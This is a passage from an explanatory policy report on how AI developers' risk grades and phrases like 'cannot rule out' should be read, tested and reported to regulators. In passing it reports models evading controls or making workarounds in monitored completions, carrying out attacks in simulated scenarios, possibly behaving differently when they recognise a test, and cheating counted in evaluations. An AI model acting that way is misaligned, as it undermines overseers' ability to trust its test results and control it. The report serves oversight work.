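In July 2026 Anthropic called the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low". In September it called the misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 "low", the same grade it gave Mythos 5.1 that month. An official could easily conclude that the newer models behave worse.

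The measured frequencies give little support for that. Anthropic reported the same upper limit for workarounds by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, 0.01% of monitored completions. In the UK researchers' simulated scenarios, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each reached the most serious stage in at most 1% of samples, though it is unclear whether either model recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic said it gave Mythos 5.1 the higher grade because it was more uncertain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Greater uncertainty alone can justify such a change. Suppose a developer's central estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and it is about 95% sure that the true figure is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000. After an unexpected incident, it keeps the same central estimate but widens the range to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000.

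| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the true figure is above 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 16% |
| Average over all the possibilities | 2 in 100,000 | 14 in 100,000 |

These figures are invented, and they assume a bell curve over powers of ten. The average rises sevenfold because the wider range includes much larger risks. Wilson and colleagues show a similar effect with hiring tools. In their illustration, a tool counts as unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. The average ratio stays at 85%, but greater variability makes an unfair result over 60% more likely.

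If the September grades reflect doubts about Anthropic's methods, the July grade may also be unreliable, because the company presumably used similar methods for Opus 5. The EU code requires a developer to update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that an incident, including one with a similar model, has seriously weakened its case for release. An official should therefore ask whether Opus 5 still merits its "very low" grade. Anthropic could naturally answer in its periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together.

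### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical" at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it declared that the model had. The Critical level, unlike "low", has a published description, so a reviewer can look for evidence of each part of it separately, such as the ability to find unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

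The August phrase fits any probability above zero, so readers can't tell from it how much the company learned before September. Suppose OpenAI was 90% sure when it made the declaration. If it had been 60% sure in August, it needed new evidence that was six times as likely if the model had the capability as if it didn't. If it had been only 5% sure, the evidence had to be 171 times as likely. A few routine tests might provide the weaker evidence, but the stronger evidence would mean something surprising had happened within weeks.

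Officials may do better to treat "cannot rule out" as a statement about the burden of proof. If a developer applies its strictest safeguards unless tests show that a model is below the Critical level, those safeguards already apply at the time of the August statement, and the later declaration changes little in practice. If the developer instead waits until it is sure the model has reached that level, protection is weaker in the weeks between the two. How worried an official should be in August therefore depends on which policy the developer follows.

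The EU code offers a more informative way to describe such a situation. Developers estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier their models have reached, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution. They also need a safety margin in case tests failed to draw out everything a model can do. To use invented figures, an official would have learned much more from "We put the chance that Astra is already at this level at 20% to 50%."

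OpenAI uses "Critical" for a level of capability, which is a grade of hazard, while the EU code gives "critical" as an example of a grade of risk. An official who handles reports from several developers could see the word used in both senses and confuse them.

### How reviewers make a grade testable

An outside reviewer can't test whether a risk is "low" until someone breaks the grade into narrower claims.

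| Developer's words | Questions a reviewer can investigate |
|---|---|
| "The misalignment risk is low" | How often did the model evade controls, and in which settings? What rate would have led to a higher grade? |
| "We cannot rule out the Critical level" | Which parts of the definition has the model failed to meet? What result would rule the level out? |
| "Our safeguards reduce the risk" | How often do skilled attackers get past the filters? What can the model do without them? |

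METR did something similar when it published a separate time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol under each rule for counting cheating. The UK researchers measured how often Mythos 5 carried out attacks in simulated scenarios, and others can try to reproduce that rate. But the scenarios involved cyberattack challenges, so they could not test Anthropic's claim that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A reviewer who replaces a grade with a measurable claim often measures something slightly different, and should explain the difference.

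Reviewers also need access. Under the EU code, developers give some outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and access to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Without that version, a reviewer who found no dangerous behaviour could not tell whether the model was harmless or the filters had worked. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

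### Does expertise help?

There is little evidence of how officials interpret "low" or "cannot rule out", or what probability they attach to either. Their documented views concern the reporting system as a whole. California's Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough, and Illinois decided that developers' own accounts needed an independent check.

No published experiment appears to have given AI regulators or auditors a developer's risk report and measured what they inferred. The large studies of probability words mostly tested students, university staff and members of the public. The evidence on specialists comes from other fields and is mixed. As described earlier, psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics in their own fields more narrowly than lay readers did, but other scholars did not clearly do so. Many doctors also misjudge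 what positive test results mean.

If this pattern holds, familiarity with AI testing will help officials more than seniority or general scientific training. New York gave its reports to a department that supervises banks and insurers, and California and Illinois gave many of theirs to emergency agencies. Staff at these agencies may know a lot about risk but little about how an AI agent behaves in a sandbox. Wilson and colleagues similarly count some of the people who make decisions based on risk assessments as lay readers.

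In an experiment, researchers could give officials, professional auditors and lay readers versions of the same risk report that describe the risk as "low", give a range of probabilities, or do both. Readers would then estimate the risk as a percentage, say what evidence they would request next, and say whether they would allow the release. The evidence request matters most for a regulator, because an official who misreads "low" but asks for the right test results may still reach a good decision.

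### What risk science recommends

Wilson and colleagues advise evaluators to begin by listing the harms that could credibly occur, including any that have never happened, so that rare but severe ones aren't overlooked. Evaluators should then describe how severe each important harm could be, how likely it is and how uncertain they are.

Regulators and outside reviewers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is random variation, which never disappears. An agent that fails in 8% of runs, for example, will not always fail in exactly 8 of every 100. The other comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and can shrink with more research. An official needs to know which kind dominates, because another 1,000 runs of the same test would do little to show whether recognising the test changes the model's behaviour.

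For uncertainty from lack of knowledge, they suggest giving a range of probabilities with a familiar comparison, such as coin flips. A chance between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of getting two heads in two flips and the chance of getting one head in one flip. For smaller risks, a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 lies roughly between the chances of getting 20 heads in a row and 10 heads in a row.

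The evaluator should also grade the knowledge behind the estimate as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk scientists that probabilities with such a grade are more informative and trustworthy than those with other statements of uncertainty. Even careful work on a new hazard may get a "weak" grade because it rests on very little data, and an official who punished developers for admitting this would soon stop receiving honest grades.

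Following this advice, a developer might replace "the risk is low" with "the risk is low, between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 this year, but our knowledge is weak because no such event has occurred and the model may detect when it is being tested". The longer version gives an official both the estimate and the reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Wilson and colleagues also propose an AI Risk Report Card to standardise how evaluators present such results. They found that several earlier cards for describing an AI system's impact mention risk but give little guidance on uncertainty. Nobody has yet shown that their card helps readers, and they call for studies of whether it does. They developed it for fairness in hiring, where researchers can count thousands of decisions, so it may work less well for rare catastrophes.

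### The case against compulsory numbers

Legislators could require every developer to publish a probability for each catastrophic risk. Officials could then compare developers, and later events would help show which ones had been too optimistic. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, the figure would mostly reflect the judgement of the developer's staff. If one company published 0.01% and another 0.1%, customers might choose the first because they thought it was ten times safer, when the second had only been more cautious in its estimate.

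Requiring a number would also give developers a reason to produce a favourable one. A company could choose easier tests, define the harm more narrowly, or publish a range so wide that no outcome could prove it wrong. The experiments on choosing between numbers and words suggest that hazards nobody can measure might get less attention. Small developers would face extra costs, and both the EU code and California's law have provisions meant to limit the burden on smaller companies.

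These objections are strong reasons not to require developers to publish a probability of catastrophe, but much weaker reasons not to publish results they have already counted. A company that made 200 runs knows how many went wrong, and with little effort it can publish that number, the total and the test conditions. The EU code already makes developers give such results to the AI Office, but the public may see only a high-level description. California requires a summary of the results without specifying what it must contain.

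A workable rule could require developers to report test results as counts, and let them express judgements in words if they define the scale and state what would change a rating. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to try this without a new law, if its rulemaking power covers the form of the reports. It could start with developers' own thresholds. For example, if a developer calls a risk "low" because its model evaded controls in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs, the department could require it to publish that limit and report any month in which the rate exceeded it.
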